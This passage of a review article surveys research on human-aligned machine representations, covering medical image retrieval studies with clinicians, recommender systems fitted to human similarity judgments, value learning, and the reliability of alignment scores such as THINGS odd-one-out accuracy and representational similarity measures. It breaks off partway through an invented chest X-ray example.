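Later work suggests that people and machines can also be combined by pooling their separate answers. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that pooled diagnoses from doctors and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only AI systems, because doctors and AI systems made different mistakes. Pooling also avoids some over-reliance, since no doctor has to decide whether to believe the machine.

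Besides sharing a geometry, people and AI can be aligned in how confident they are about the same cases. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports an experiment in which 703 people played a card game with AI advice, and links the usefulness of the advice to how well the AI's confidence fits people's own. This kind of alignment may matter just as much as a shared geometry to someone deciding whether to follow a recommendation.

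### Clinicians and similar cases

The studies of clinicians show mixed results on whether similar cases help. Most compare retrieval with no retrieval, so they can't show whether alignment makes the cases more helpful.

In the largest trial, seeing similar cases did not improve accuracy. Tschandl and Rinner gave their 302 raters a classifier's probabilities and also similar images with known diagnoses, which they retrieved with the same classifier. Raters averaged 16.5 seconds per decision with the images, compared with 4.6 with the probabilities, and they looked at fewer images as the test went on. One possible reason, which Liu's team gives, is that an ordinary classifier finds poor matches. Another is that comparing many images across seven diagnoses is hard work, which aligned retrieval would not change.

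In a smaller dermatology study, *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, nine participants raised their average accuracy from 62.2% to 84.9% when they saw retrieved images. But the most common diagnosis among the six retrieved images was right 89% of the time, so someone who always chose it without looking at the images would have beaten the average participant. The gain therefore does not show that people learned anything from the images' resemblance to the case. Two participants did better than this method, which suggests that they combined the most common diagnosis with their own judgment.

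For lung scans, the clearest benefit was speed. *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system* (Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues, 2022) tested eight radiologists reading chest scans with and without a retrieval system. The system cut reading time by an estimated 31.3%, after adjusting for differences between readers and for whether they looked anything up. The unadjusted average fell by about 20%, from 279 to 222 seconds. The radiologists used the system roughly a year after their first session, so experience may have contributed. The system also provided lists of possible diagnoses and links to reference articles, either of which could have saved time even if the similar scans didn't help.

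The accuracy figures in the paper's summary, 42.2% with the system and 34.7% without, cover only scans for which the radiologists looked up information. Across all scans, accuracy was 46.7% with the system and 44.9% without, a much smaller difference.

More recent studies are more encouraging. Rumberger, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions*, report that retrieval helped radiologists classify growths around the eye. Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the gap*, review a 2025 study in which nine readers classified a pattern of lung scarring more accurately, and agreed with one another more often, when they saw the three most similar scans. But they say radiology still has no commercial retrieval system of this kind. They add that even a close visual match can mislead if its diagnosis is unreliable,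 a problem that better alignment can't fix.

Liu's team next hopes to work with medical experts, who may judge differently from laypeople and may need less help from obvious resemblances.

### Prototype explanations

Some models, such as part-prototype models, classify an image by comparing its parts with parts of training images, so the examples they show are ones they used to classify it. This avoids the worry that examples from an unrelated model may not reflect how the classifier works, although people may still not see why the model treats two parts as similar.

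In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested such a model with nine sonographers and an obstetrics trainee. The participants estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images, first unaided, then with the model's estimates, and finally with explanations as well, in the form of example images and heatmaps. Their average error was 23.5 days unaided, 15.7 with the estimates and 14.3 once the explanations were added. The last improvement was not statistically significant, and because everyone went through the stages in the same order, practice could account for it. The model's average error was 9.4 days.

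The study also measured how often people relied on the model appropriately, meaning that they followed it when it was more accurate than they were and did not follow it when it was less accurate. Reliance was appropriate 65.8% of the time with estimates alone and 69.2% with explanations, again not a significant difference. With explanations, participants more often ignored a better estimate than followed a worse one, which helps explain why they were still much less accurate than the model.

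Explanations slightly raised participants' confidence in their answers but not their trust in the model. Some found the examples helpful, while others found them confusing or noticed that the model did not estimate age as a clinician would. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that this mismatch lowered trust. Training on clinicians' similarity judgments might reduce the mismatch, but the study did not test that.

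More confidence is not always good. A 2026 review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found 11 studies in which clinicians' trust broadly matched the AI's competence. In three of these, some clinicians still relied on the AI too much or used it to confirm what they already believed, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

The effect of explanations in the ultrasound study also varied widely between people. Some participants made bigger errors with explanations than without them, while those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve. Nothing the researchers had recorded beforehand, including age, experience and attitudes to AI, predicted who would benefit.

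## Do human-aligned representations improve recommendation and personalisation?

Like case-based decision support, a recommender system chooses items to show a person. But no film or recipe is correct in the way a diagnosis can be, so the test is whether people find the suggestions useful. Fitting a system's similarity measure to human judgments makes its suggestions more useful, at least compared with similarity rules that designers make up themselves. But recommendations based only on what other users liked did at least as well in two of three film studies.

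### Two kinds of similarity

Content-based recommenders compare descriptions of items, such as the genres of two films. Collaborative filtering compares who bought, watched or liked them. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose five people visit a camping shop. Three buy tent A and a headlamp, the fourth buys only the headlamp and the fifth buys tent B. Each product can be represented by five numbers, one per person, with a 1 if that person bought it and a 0 if not. The cosine similarity is 0.87 for tent A and the headlamp but 0 for the two tents, because nobody bought both.

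The right kind of similarity depends on what the recommendation is for. Most people would pick the headlamp as the odd one out among tent A, tent B and a headlamp. Someone still choosing a tent would rather see tent B, but the headlamp is the better suggestion for someone who has just bought tent A.

Large systems compress these long lists. A common method, matrix factorisation, gives each user *u* a short list of numbers p_u and each item *i* a short list q_i, and adjusts them until

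p_u · q_i ≈ the rating that user *u* gave item *i*

The lists q_i are representations in which two films tend to be close together if the same people like them. The method does not require anyone to see the two films as similar.

### What makes two items seem alike?

Trattner and Jannach (2019), in *Learning to Recommend Similar Items from Human Judgements*, set out to learn a similarity function from people. They asked online workers to rate the similarity of pairs of main dishes from a recipe website on a scale from 1 to 5. The 6,000 candidate pairs ranged from very similar to very different by simple measures. Of the 381 people who finished, 171 passed an attention check, which left 1,539 judgments. The same procedure for films gave 1,395 judgments. Starke, Larsen and Trattner (2021), in *Predicting Feature-based Similarity in the News Domain Using Human Judgments*, repeated the procedure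 with political articles from the *Washington Post* and kept 2,169 judgments.

Both teams then computed about 20 simple measures of similarity for each pair, such as the overlap between two ingredient lists. The table gives the rank correlation between people's ratings and the best measure of each type:

| Property compared | Recipes | Films | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
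| Picture | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Main text (ingredients, plot or article) | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Genre or news subcategory | – | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Date | – | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Tags added by viewers | – | 0.49 | – |
| Viewers' ratings (matrix factorisation) | – | 0.37 | – |

What people said they paid attention to was a poor guide to how they judged similarity. Participants said the photo and title mattered most for recipes and the cooking directions least, yet similarity between directions had a correlation of 0.54 with their judgments, higher than similarity between photos. They also said a film's release date hardly mattered. News readers rated the headline's importance 4.2 out of 5, but no measure of headline similarity closely matched their judgments.

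Some of this mismatch may come from the measures themselves. Most of the headline measures compare strings of letters, so they miss the similarity between two differently worded headlines about the same event. The best photo measure for recipes used VGG-16, the image classifier whose dimensions reflect appearance more than meaning. A low correlation can therefore mean either that people ignored the photos or that they judged the photos' similarity differently from VGG-16.

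No single property was enough, so Trattner and Jannach combined them in a weighted sum:

predicted similarity = β₀ + β₁ · sim₁ + β₂ · sim₂ + …

The weights β were fitted to people's ratings, with a penalty on large weights because many of the measures overlap. The best model explained 51% of the variation in ratings for recipes and 36% for films.

Starke and colleagues report that their best model explains 33% of the variation in news ratings, which they call comparable to the result for films, but their error figures imply a much weaker fit. Always predicting the average rating gives a typical error (root mean square) of 0.965 points, and their best model gives 0.910, so the model explains 1 − (0.910/0.965)², or about 11%, of the variation. The same calculation reproduces the published figures for recipes and films. Since 0.33 is about the square root of 0.11, the news figure is probably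 a correlation that should have been squared.

News may be harder partly because readers judged most pairs of articles to be very different, which leaves little variation to predict. Starke and colleagues also used articles that were several years old, which readers may not have remembered well. They suggest comparing the people and places that articles mention.

None of these studies has a noise ceiling, because almost every pair had only one rater. Some of the unexplained variation must come from differences between people. Adding each rater's age, gender and cooking habits to the recipe model raised the share of variation it explained from 51% to 53%.

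### From similar to useful

A function that predicts ratings of pairs may still make poor recommendations, so Trattner and Jannach tested theirs on new participants, 349 for recipes and 837 for films. Each person saw five recipes or films, each with five recommendations, and said how similar each recommendation was and how likely they were to try it. The experimenters randomly assigned each person one way of choosing the recommendations: the combined model, a single property such as the title, or chance. The film study also tested viewers' tags and matrix factorisation.

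In both studies, the combined models' recommendations were among those that people found most similar and most wanted to try, clearly ahead of random ones. But the best simple methods did about as well. For recipes, people were about equally interested in dishes chosen by title or ingredients alone. For films, tags and matrix factorisation matched the combined models on similarity and interest, and matrix factorisation had the highest average interest. With roughly 60 to 70 people per method, the studies could have missed modest differences.

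The matrix factorisation result is the most informative for the argument about human-like geometry. Matrix factorisation had a correlation of only 0.37 with people's ratings of pairs, compared with 0.56 for genre. But people found the five nearest films it chose as similar as those chosen by the models trained on human judgments. Genre alone was not among the leading methods on this test.

One likely reason is that a recommender uses only the top of its ranking. Comparing genres distinguishes westerns from cartoons well, which raises a correlation computed across all kinds of pairs, but it can't pick the best five from hundreds of westerns with the same genre labels. Genre captures what vision research calls coarse-grained similarity, while choosing recommendations depends on fine-grained similarity. A single score for agreement with people can therefore rank recommenders in the wrong order.

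A drawback of the lists with the most similar items was that people in both studies found them less varied and less surprising. For recipes, random lists had the highest average rating for excitement, although the differences between methods could be due to chance.

Yao and Harper (2018), in *Judging similarity*, separated similarity from relevance more directly. They collected more than 22,000 evaluations of film pairs, asking participants how similar the films were and whether they would recommend the second to someone who liked the first. They also surveyed more than 700 people about what they expect from such recommendations. According to Trattner and Jannach, the study found that similarity and relevance can conflict, so the film most similar to one a person enjoyed is not always the best recommendation. Trattner and Jannach did not find this conflict in their own results, where the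 methods that produced the most similar items also attracted the most interest.

The two studies also disagree about behavioural data. Yao and Harper compared six algorithms and found that those using the films' content did better on both similarity and recommendation quality than those using ratings or clicks. Matrix factorisation did only moderately well. Trattner and Jannach suspect that the results differed because of the setting, since their participants judged each film as part of a list, while Yao and Harper's judged one pair at a time. A list is closer to what people see on a real site.

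A smaller study had a similar result to Trattner and Jannach's. In *Content-Based Top-N Recommendations With Perceived Similarity*, Wang, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) built two content-based film recommenders and used people's similarity judgments to set the weights in one of them. People significantly preferred that one, which is direct evidence that human judgments can improve a recommender. But Trattner and Jannach report that the study's 79 participants gave the highest ratings to a third method, collaborative filtering. Its recommendations drew on each person's long-term tastes, whereas "more like this" lists are the same for everyone, so knowing what a person likes may matter more than knowing which films are similar.

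All of these results rest on what people said, but *A Field Study of Related Video Recommendations* (Zhong, Menezes and colleagues, 2018) measured what people did when a site suggested related film trailers. Click-through rates were highest for the most similar trailers and for the newest ones, which were chosen without regard to similarity. The newest also led to the most engagement with the trailers themselves.

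Recommender systems also use similarity functions to keep lists varied. The standard measure, intra-list similarity, is the average similarity of all pairs of items in a list. A low value is supposed to mean a diverse list, but whether people see it that way depends on the similarity function. With vectors from matrix factorisation, the measure tracks how varied people find lists of films but is unreliable for recipes. With descriptive data, comparing ingredients and directions works for recipes, but comparing genres shows no reliable link for films. A system could therefore improve its diversity score without users finding its lists more varied.

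### How human-like are the embeddings in use?

Many newer search and recommendation systems compare items with general-purpose embedding models instead of hand-picked properties. *Aligned Machine*, a November 2026 benchmark, tests how well such models agree with people. On its website, participants see two pairs of items and choose the pair that is more similar. Each pair contains two words, two photographs or one of each. A model's choice is the pair with the higher cosine similarity. In the first release, 115 participants made 25 choices each, and the researchers compared these 2,875 choices with those of 12 widely used models.

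Guessing would give 50% agreement:

| Models and task | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Seven text models, words only | 57–69% |
| Five image-and-text models, average of all tasks | 52.2–56.5% |
| The same five, photographs only | 58.5–63.5% |
| The same five, words with photographs | 51.5–56.1% |
| The same five, words only | lowest, with some below 50% |

OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored highest, at 69%. The image-and-text models, four versions of CLIP and one of SigLIP, were weakest on comparisons between words. The researchers suggest that learning to match pictures with captions leaves these models less room for fine distinctions between words.

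The low scores may understate how well the models judge similarity. The benchmark pairs words at random, so a person may have to choose between two pairs that have little in common, and participants often disagreed with one another, which lowers the noise ceiling. The benchmark also uses only single words and everyday photographs, and it doesn't test recommendations. It does show that designers can't assume a standard embedding orders items as people would. The film studies show that an embedding can order items differently from people and still give recommendations they want.

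### Learning what people value

Personalisation can also mean learning what a person approves of. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) asked whether a system with more human-like representations learns this faster and does less harm while learning.

Their example is a robot that steals some candy and gets a penalty. It should conclude that stealing other things is wrong too, without having to try each one. What it concludes depends on which actions it represents as similar. In the simplest case, with feedback on only one action, the predicted value of a new action is

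predicted value = similarity to the known action × value of the known action

Suppose stealing candy has a value of −50, where 0 is neutral, and the robot represents stealing a bicycle as similar to it (0.8) and buying candy as less similar (0.3). It predicts −40 for stealing the bicycle and −15 for buying candy. A robot that gave more weight to the candy than to the theft might have these similarities reversed, and would then choose stealing the bicycle over buying candy.

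The experiment used 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated the morality of each action from 0 to 100 and the similarity of each pair. The learner was a simple program that used a fixed table of similarities from one of about 20 language models. It trained on 25 of the actions for 1,000 rounds. In each round it chose one of ten available actions, received a score close to the human rating and updated its predictions. The experimenters then stopped the learning and had it choose among the other 25. They counted any action that people had rated below 50 as bad, and measured alignment as the rank correlation between the language model's similarities and people's.

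These are the correlations between alignment and the learner's performance on morality:

| | Average score | Number of bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| While learning, on the first 25 actions | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Afterwards, on the 25 unseen actions | 0.63 | −0.69 |

Learners with more human-like similarities did much better on actions they had never tried. The correlations were even stronger (0.77 and −0.77) when the experimenters measured alignment using only the similarities between seen and unseen actions. This fits their mathematical analysis, in which errors in those similarities are the most harmful.

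The evidence that alignment makes the learning itself safer is much weaker. In the morality test, better-aligned learners took slightly more bad actions while learning. The experimenters repeated the test with nine other values, including honesty, fairness and loyalty. During learning, better-aligned learners took slightly fewer bad actions for six of the ten values and slightly more for the other four. On unseen actions, they took fewer bad ones for nine of the ten. The exception was an action's difficulty, perhaps because that depends on who has to do it.

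The paper reports very small p-values for nearly all of these correlations, but they could be that small only if it treated each model's 100 repeated runs as separate data points. Counting each of the about 20 models once, a correlation of 0.36 could easily be due to chance, while one of 0.63 would still be statistically significant.

Two further tests help show that the similarities themselves made the difference. When the experimenters gradually blended each model's similarities with people's, performance improved on every measure. They also gave the learner a table that treated actions as similar if their descriptions were about equally long. The learner took 594 bad actions in 1,000 rounds when learning morality with this table, compared with 38 when it used people's own similarity ratings. When the goal was to choose long descriptions, the length table worked better than the human one.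 Human-like similarity therefore helps when the task follows human distinctions, but can hinder learning otherwise.

This experiment tested personalisation only loosely. The scores for the ten values were averaged over 20 raters, so the program learned a group's values rather than one person's. It had only 25 actions to learn from, but it received 1,000 rounds of feedback, which is more than most users would give. Wynn and colleagues also tested nine chatbots that chose actions based on the descriptions and earlier scores. Most took less than one bad action on average, and alignment correlated only weakly with their scores (0.10) and bad actions (−0.16). The task was probably too easy for models already trained extensively on human preferences.

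The study measures how well a program learns and generalises human ratings. Nobody had to predict or explain what the program would do, so the study provides no evidence about interpretability.

### Editable profiles and named features

Some recent recommenders let people read and change what the system has inferred about them. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest example, a Meta system on Instagram and Facebook. A language model turns a user's recent activity into a list of interests in plain words. The user can, for example, remove "reality TV" and add "painting", and the system keeps these changes even if later activity suggests otherwise.

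The list seems readable and mostly right. In 7,261 ratings, 393 users judged about 88.5% of the interests they saw to be accurate. To find out what made an edit take effect, the team randomly assigned users to versions of the system with more and more parts switched off, and measured how often a newly added interest led to a matching video the same day. Removing the boost in ranking lowered this rate by 8.7 percentage points. Also removing the reserved places at the top of the feed lowered it by another 11.1 points, and then removing the dedicated search for matching videos lowered it by another 13.7. Removing the parts in a different order might have changed how much of the drop was attributed to each.

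These gains come from connecting a named interest to each stage of the recommender. Human-like geometry plays little part in the system's behavioural matching. The system checks an inferred interest against a user's history partly by using a space in which items are close together if the same people engage with them. It uses the same kind of similarity to find new videos for interests that already have some history.

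Agreement with people matters more when a user adds an interest that has no history. The system must then classify videos by content alone, and it will disappoint a user who adds painting, for example, if its classifications differ from theirs. Guo and colleagues train a separate model to score how well a video fits an interest. This is a narrower requirement than matching people's similarity judgements across all videos.

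Research systems describe each user with a written profile instead of the usual list of numbers. A user could correct this profile, for example by deleting a dislike that the system inferred wrongly (*Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, 2026). *SteerEval* (2026) notes that most studies find such recommenders about as accurate as existing ones, sometimes better, and that their main intended benefit is transparency and control. However, *SciNUP* (2025) cites a study of music listeners that found only a weak correlation between how well a profile seemed to represent them and how good the recommendations were.

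The clearest evidence that readable features don't require human-like geometry comes from sparse autoencoders. *From Knots to Knobs* (2026) applies one to a recommender that learned only from users' interactions with items. Most of the features responded to a single concept, and researchers could match features to named concepts and turn them up to steer the recommendations. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) reports similar results for models that predict a user's next choice, and changing a feature had effects that fitted its interpretation. In both cases, researchers named the features by analysing a model that had already learned from behaviour, without training it on similarity judgments.

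Controls of this kind also help test the last step of the argument for human-aligned representations, that the output depends on what people recognise. If removing "reality TV" reliably removes reality shows from the feed, the user has some evidence that the label names something the system acts on. Training on similarity judgments doesn't provide this check. However, the evidence covers only the named interest, and much of the ranking at Meta still depends on representations that users can't see.

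## Does a high alignment score show that a model represents things as people do?

A designer choosing a representation for a recommender or a diagnostic aid can compare candidates by how often they match people's similarity judgments. A model not fitted to these judgments is unlikely to score well by accident. But most of the highest scores come from models trained to match people, which may score well only because they had enough adjustable weights to imitate human answers.

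### Can the score identify the right model?

Nobody knows exactly what a person's representation looks like, so there is no answer key for checking the score. Avitan and Golan got around this by using models in place of people. Their test, known as model recovery, has five steps:

1. Fit each of 20 vision models to 4.5 million THINGS choices, using a full matrix that can reweight and mix all the numbers in its representation.
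2. Adjust each fitted model's temperature until its answers vary as much as people's do.
3. Choose one fitted model as the source, and draw artificial answers to new triplets from its probabilities.
4. Go back to the 20 original models and fit each of them to the artificial answers from scratch.
5. See which model best predicts the artificial answers for images left out of the fitting.

The source model should score highest, since its representation produced the answers. The experimenters ran 600 simulations for each of 18 amounts of data, using each of the 20 models as the source 30 times. Picking a model at random would identify the source 5% of the time.

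With a few thousand training triplets, the source model ranked first less than 20% of the time. With 100,000, it ranked first less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million, less than 80%. When the experimenters added ten more models, the figure levelled off near 70%. In this larger set, the top-ranked model had the same type of architecture as the source in only 70.3% of cases, even though there were just two types, convolutional networks and vision transformers.

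A fitted score is therefore informative, but the model with the highest score on THINGS may not be the one closest to people. Real comparisons are harder than this test because the human representation is not among the candidates. The percentages depend on which models are compared, and the simulations covered only the odd-one-out task.

### Why the wrong model wins

Recovery did not improve when the experimenters reduced every model's representation to 500 numbers, so having more weights to adjust does not seem to explain why models with larger representations score higher. A regression analysis pointed to two other causes.

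Fitting pulls all the models towards the same geometry. Before fitting, the distance tables of two different models typically had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.5, and afterwards the tables were much more alike. Some models changed far more than others. Avitan and Golan measured the change as one minus the correlation between a model's distances before and after fitting. It was 0.17 for a version of CLIP and 0.62 for Inception-ResNet-v2, an older image classifier.

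Models that fitting had changed a lot were hard to identify as the source of their own artificial answers. Those answers came from the fitted geometry, which the models then had to relearn from very different original features. Another model that already had a similar geometry had less to learn and could score higher. The CLIP model, which had changed least, was consistently misidentified as the source.

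The other cause is effective dimensionality, or how many directions in the space carry a substantial share of the variation. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the amounts of variation along each direction, it is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Four equal directions give an effective dimensionality of 4, while a 90–10 split between two directions gives 1.2. After fitting, the values ranged from 16 for CLIP to 218 for EfficientNet B7, another classifier. Sources with more effective dimensions were harder to recover, perhaps because noisy answers have to determine more directions. The evidence for this cause is weaker than the evidence for changes in geometry, because the link with dimensionality was not significant under a different estimate of dimensionality, while the link with changes in geometry remained.

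### Predicting people or identifying the model

Less flexible fitting makes the source easier to identify, but the models then predict people less well. The table shows how often five of the 20 models matched people on THINGS with three degrees of fitting:

| Model | No fitting | Reweighting only | Full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 53.7% | 55.6% | 59.3% |
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 47.8% | 55.8% | 59.6% |
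| ConvNeXt-L | 44.9% | 47.5% | 53.5% |
| SimCLR-L | 38.8% | 51.0% | 56.9% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 36.9% | 39.9% | 50.7% |

ConvNeXt is six points ahead of SimCLR without fitting but more than three points behind it when a full matrix is fitted. Both rankings are valid because the unfitted score measures how a model arranges objects on its own, while the fitted score measures how much of the human arrangement a linear transformation can recover from the model's. SimCLR evidently contains much of the relevant information, but that information has little effect on its unfitted arrangement.

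AligNet is even more flexible because it adjusts every weight in a network. Avitan and Golan did not test such retraining, but the same caution applies. AligNet's high scores show that the training worked, but they are weak evidence about whether the original networks organised objects as people do. The meta-learning experiment by Demircan and colleagues is better evidence on that kind of question, because their network was not trained on human similarity choices.

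### Measures that count different things as the same

Researchers also disagree about which differences between two representations matter. In the earlier example, a matrix changed the odd one out from the dog to the fern. A measure that compares distances counts the representations before and after this change as different, but one that allows any linear transformation gives them a perfect score, because each can be computed exactly from the other.

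Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, tested how clearly different similarity measures separate families of vision models. They used 35 models, all trained on ImageNet, and grouped those with the same kind of architecture and training into families. The separation score for each measure is the average similarity within families minus the average between families, divided by the typical spread of the similarities.

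| Measure | What it allows before comparing | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis | nothing; it correlates tables of distances | 3.95 |
| Centred kernel alignment (CKA) | nothing; it compares tables of similarities | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | pairing up individual units | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | rotating or reflecting the space | 2.96 |
| Linear predictivity | any linear transformation of one model | 2.09 |
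| SVCCA | linear transformations of both models | 1.02 |

Among the measures that fit one model to another, those with more flexible fitting separate model families less, which agrees with Avitan and Golan's result. The measures with the highest separation aren't necessarily best for every purpose. Models from different families may contain much of the same linearly accessible information, in which case a low separation score is correct. Wu and colleagues don't settle whether they do.

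They also combined the measures by building a network of similar models for each measure, then merging the networks and strengthening links that appeared in several of them. The combined measure reached a separation of 12.42, far better than a simple average of the measures. It also grouped models differently, placing self-supervised convolutional networks, which learn without labels, closer to self-supervised transformers than to convolutional networks trained with labels. But a combined score doesn't show which property makes two models similar, so the individual measures are still needed.

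### Do large models agree on distances or only on neighbours?

A dispute in 2026 shows how much results can depend on the measure. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that more capable models converge on a shared representation, even if some learn from images and others from text. If so, a model might become more human-like simply by becoming more capable, although the studies in this dispute compare models only with one another.

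Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that model size inflates the usual scores in two ways. Larger models tend to represent each item with a longer list of numbers, and long lists produce some similarity by chance when there are few items to compare. Deeper models also have more layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best-matching pair. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer one gives 768 pairs, so the highest score may be high by chance.

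To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which picture went with which caption and recalculated the best match 200 times. They set a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescaled the real score:

calibrated score = (raw score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Anything below the threshold counts as zero. With a threshold of 0.40, for example, a raw score of 0.50 becomes 0.17.

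Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Similarity measured by CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability before calibration, but only 0.45 afterwards. They also measured neighbour overlap, the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common, and its correlation stayed at about 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are near one another, but not on the distances.

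In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA covers the whole space and depends on them. They added a measure that covers the whole space but ignores exact distances. It counts how many links two models share in their minimum spanning trees, where each tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the items. This overlap also grew with capability after calibration, so they conclude that agreement on which items belong together extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

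Agreement weakened when the linked items also had to be at similar distances. But two models can have very similar distances and still fail the moderate and strict versions of this test. If they place a linked pair at distances of 0.50 and 0.51, after rescaling, the tolerant setting counts the link as 0.98 of a match, the moderate one as 0.14, and the strict one as practically zero.

In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues questioned both results in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They found that a spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and that these links made up about 88% of the links the models shared. The tree measure therefore mostly captures the same information as a local measure. They also found that calibrating the best match over all layers can remove a trend. For the LLaMA-1 language models, it turned a positive trend with size (0.68) into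 a negative one (−0.85), but the trend stayed positive when they compared fixed layers instead. It is still unclear whether models converge in their overall geometry, but the evidence that they increasingly share neighbours has held up better.

Even neighbour overlap depends on the size of the test set. Ten neighbours are 1% of a set of 1,000 items but only 0.01% of a set of 100,000, so matching them in the larger set requires much finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop in overlap on large sets to this.

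Odd-one-out accuracy is also a weak test of a model's geometry, because it depends only on which of three pairs is most similar. Changing the distances between items without changing their order leaves the accuracy the same, so a high score on THINGS is not evidence that a model's distances match people's.

### Pictures that make different systems look alike

The choice of pictures can inflate a score even if nobody has fitted the model to human data. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) give the example of one system that responds to shininess and another that responds to shape. Light bulbs and balloons are both shiny and round, while dogs are neither. The two systems would have similar distance tables for pictures of these, although they respond to different properties.

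The researchers trained networks to classify images in which the position of a single added pixel revealed the category. They used six categories of people, animals and objects, and chose the pixel positions to reflect how the categories are related. In one arrangement, the pixel was near the top for inanimate things and near the bottom for animate ones, where it was on the left for humans and on the right for animals. The networks classified the images almost perfectly with the pixel but failed without it.

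Yet their distance tables matched scans of human visual cortex as well as the tables from a network trained on ordinary photographs did. The brain responds differently to animate and inanimate things, and the pixel positions had the same structure. When the researchers put the pixels in random positions, the match was significantly worse. In a similar experiment with recordings from monkeys, networks that relied on a small white patch matched the brain as well as a normal network did.

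The researchers planted these cues, and they say their results do not show that similar cues explain any published finding. But related categories in ordinary photographs tend to share colours, textures and shapes, so similar cues could plausibly occur naturally. A later workshop paper from the same line of work, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, argues that researchers need to alter images experimentally to remove such cues. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* warns that standard measures can't distinguish networks that share the same circuits from networks that only produce matching outputs.

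A low score can also mislead. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, describe four artificial neurons that encode direction, each responding most to a different direction. If those directions are north, east, south and west, then north and east activate different neurons and have a similarity of 0. If all four directions are rotated by 45 degrees, north and east activate one neuron in common, and their similarity rises to 0.5. A suitable readout can recover every direction perfectly from either code, so the two codes are equally useful despite their different geometries.

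### Harder tests

The simplest safeguard is to report a model's score both with and without fitting. This doesn't help with a model that learned from human judgments during training, because the fitting is built into its representations and can't be left out. Such a model needs a test that its training did not prepare it for.

Avitan and Golan always scored models on images left out of the fitting, but the wrong model still often scored highest. They recommend testing on pictures of a different kind from those used in fitting, especially pictures on which the models disagree. Most models will pick the candelabra as the odd one out from a cat, a dog and a candelabra, so people's answers to that triplet reveal little about which model is better.

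Simulations in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) support choosing pictures on which models disagree. For all three families of stimuli tested, these sets identified the model that had generated the data more often than random sets did. The AligNet team also checked triplets on which an aligned and an unaligned model disagreed, so its result is stronger evidence than a high average score, though it shows only which of the two models is closer to people.

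Dujmović and colleagues recommend using several measures, more varied sets of pictures and experiments that change one property at a time. If a model seems to group animals by shape, for example, researchers can keep the shapes and swap the textures. Avitan and Golan suggest restricting the fitting, for instance by requiring non-negative numbers so that features can't cancel each other out.

### If the aim is a useful system

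Many of these problems matter less for building a good product than for developing a theory of the mind. Avitan and Golan note that in some applications, such as brain–computer interfaces, accurate prediction is useful whatever the mechanism. Similarly, a shop only needs its search to return shirts that customers find similar, even if another model would better explain how customers see shirts.

The score should then come from the version the system will use. That is the fitted score if the shop applies a fitted matrix before searching, and the unfitted score if it searches the original embeddings. Retrieval uses only the nearest items, so agreement on neighbours matters more than agreement on all distances. A lead of a few tenths of a point on THINGS, like CLIP's over ViT-L/16, is a poor reason to choose a model, because the gLocal experiments showed that even representations with equal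 scores can differ greatly in usefulness.

Hidden cues remain a practical problem because a system that relies on them can fail when they disappear. The networks that relied on a single pixel had excellent similarity scores but were useless on ordinary pictures. A hospital testing a system that retrieves similar skin lesions should therefore use photographs from its own clinics and check whether it retrieves the same cases after cropping out any ruler in the photograph.

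## Does a shared geometry mean shared reasoning?

Even a perfectly reliable alignment score would measure only what a model encodes. The readout can use any part of that information and ignore the rest, so a model may arrange cases as people do and still reach its outputs in a way nobody would guess from the arrangement. This is the main objection to the last step of the argument for human-aligned representations, the claim that what people recognise also drives the output.

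### Four X-rays and a hospital marker

An invented example shows how far apart geometry and output can be. Suppose a model represents each chest X-ray with two numbers. The first is 1 if the lungs show visible disease and −1 if they don't. The second is 0.1 if the film carries the marker of North Hospital and −0.1 if it carries the marker of South Hospital. Four X-rays cover the possible combinations:

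| X-ray | Lungs | Marker | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | diseased | North | (1, 0.1) |
| B | diseased | South | (1, −0.1) |
| C | healthy | North | (−1, 0.1) |
| D | healthy | South | (−1, −0.1) |

People judge how similar the X-rays are by looking only at the lungs. The next table compares the people's squared distances with the model's. For example, the model's squared distance between A and D is the sum of the squared differences in each number: 2² + 0.2² = 4.04.

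| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0 | 0.04 |
| C–D | 0 | 0.04 |
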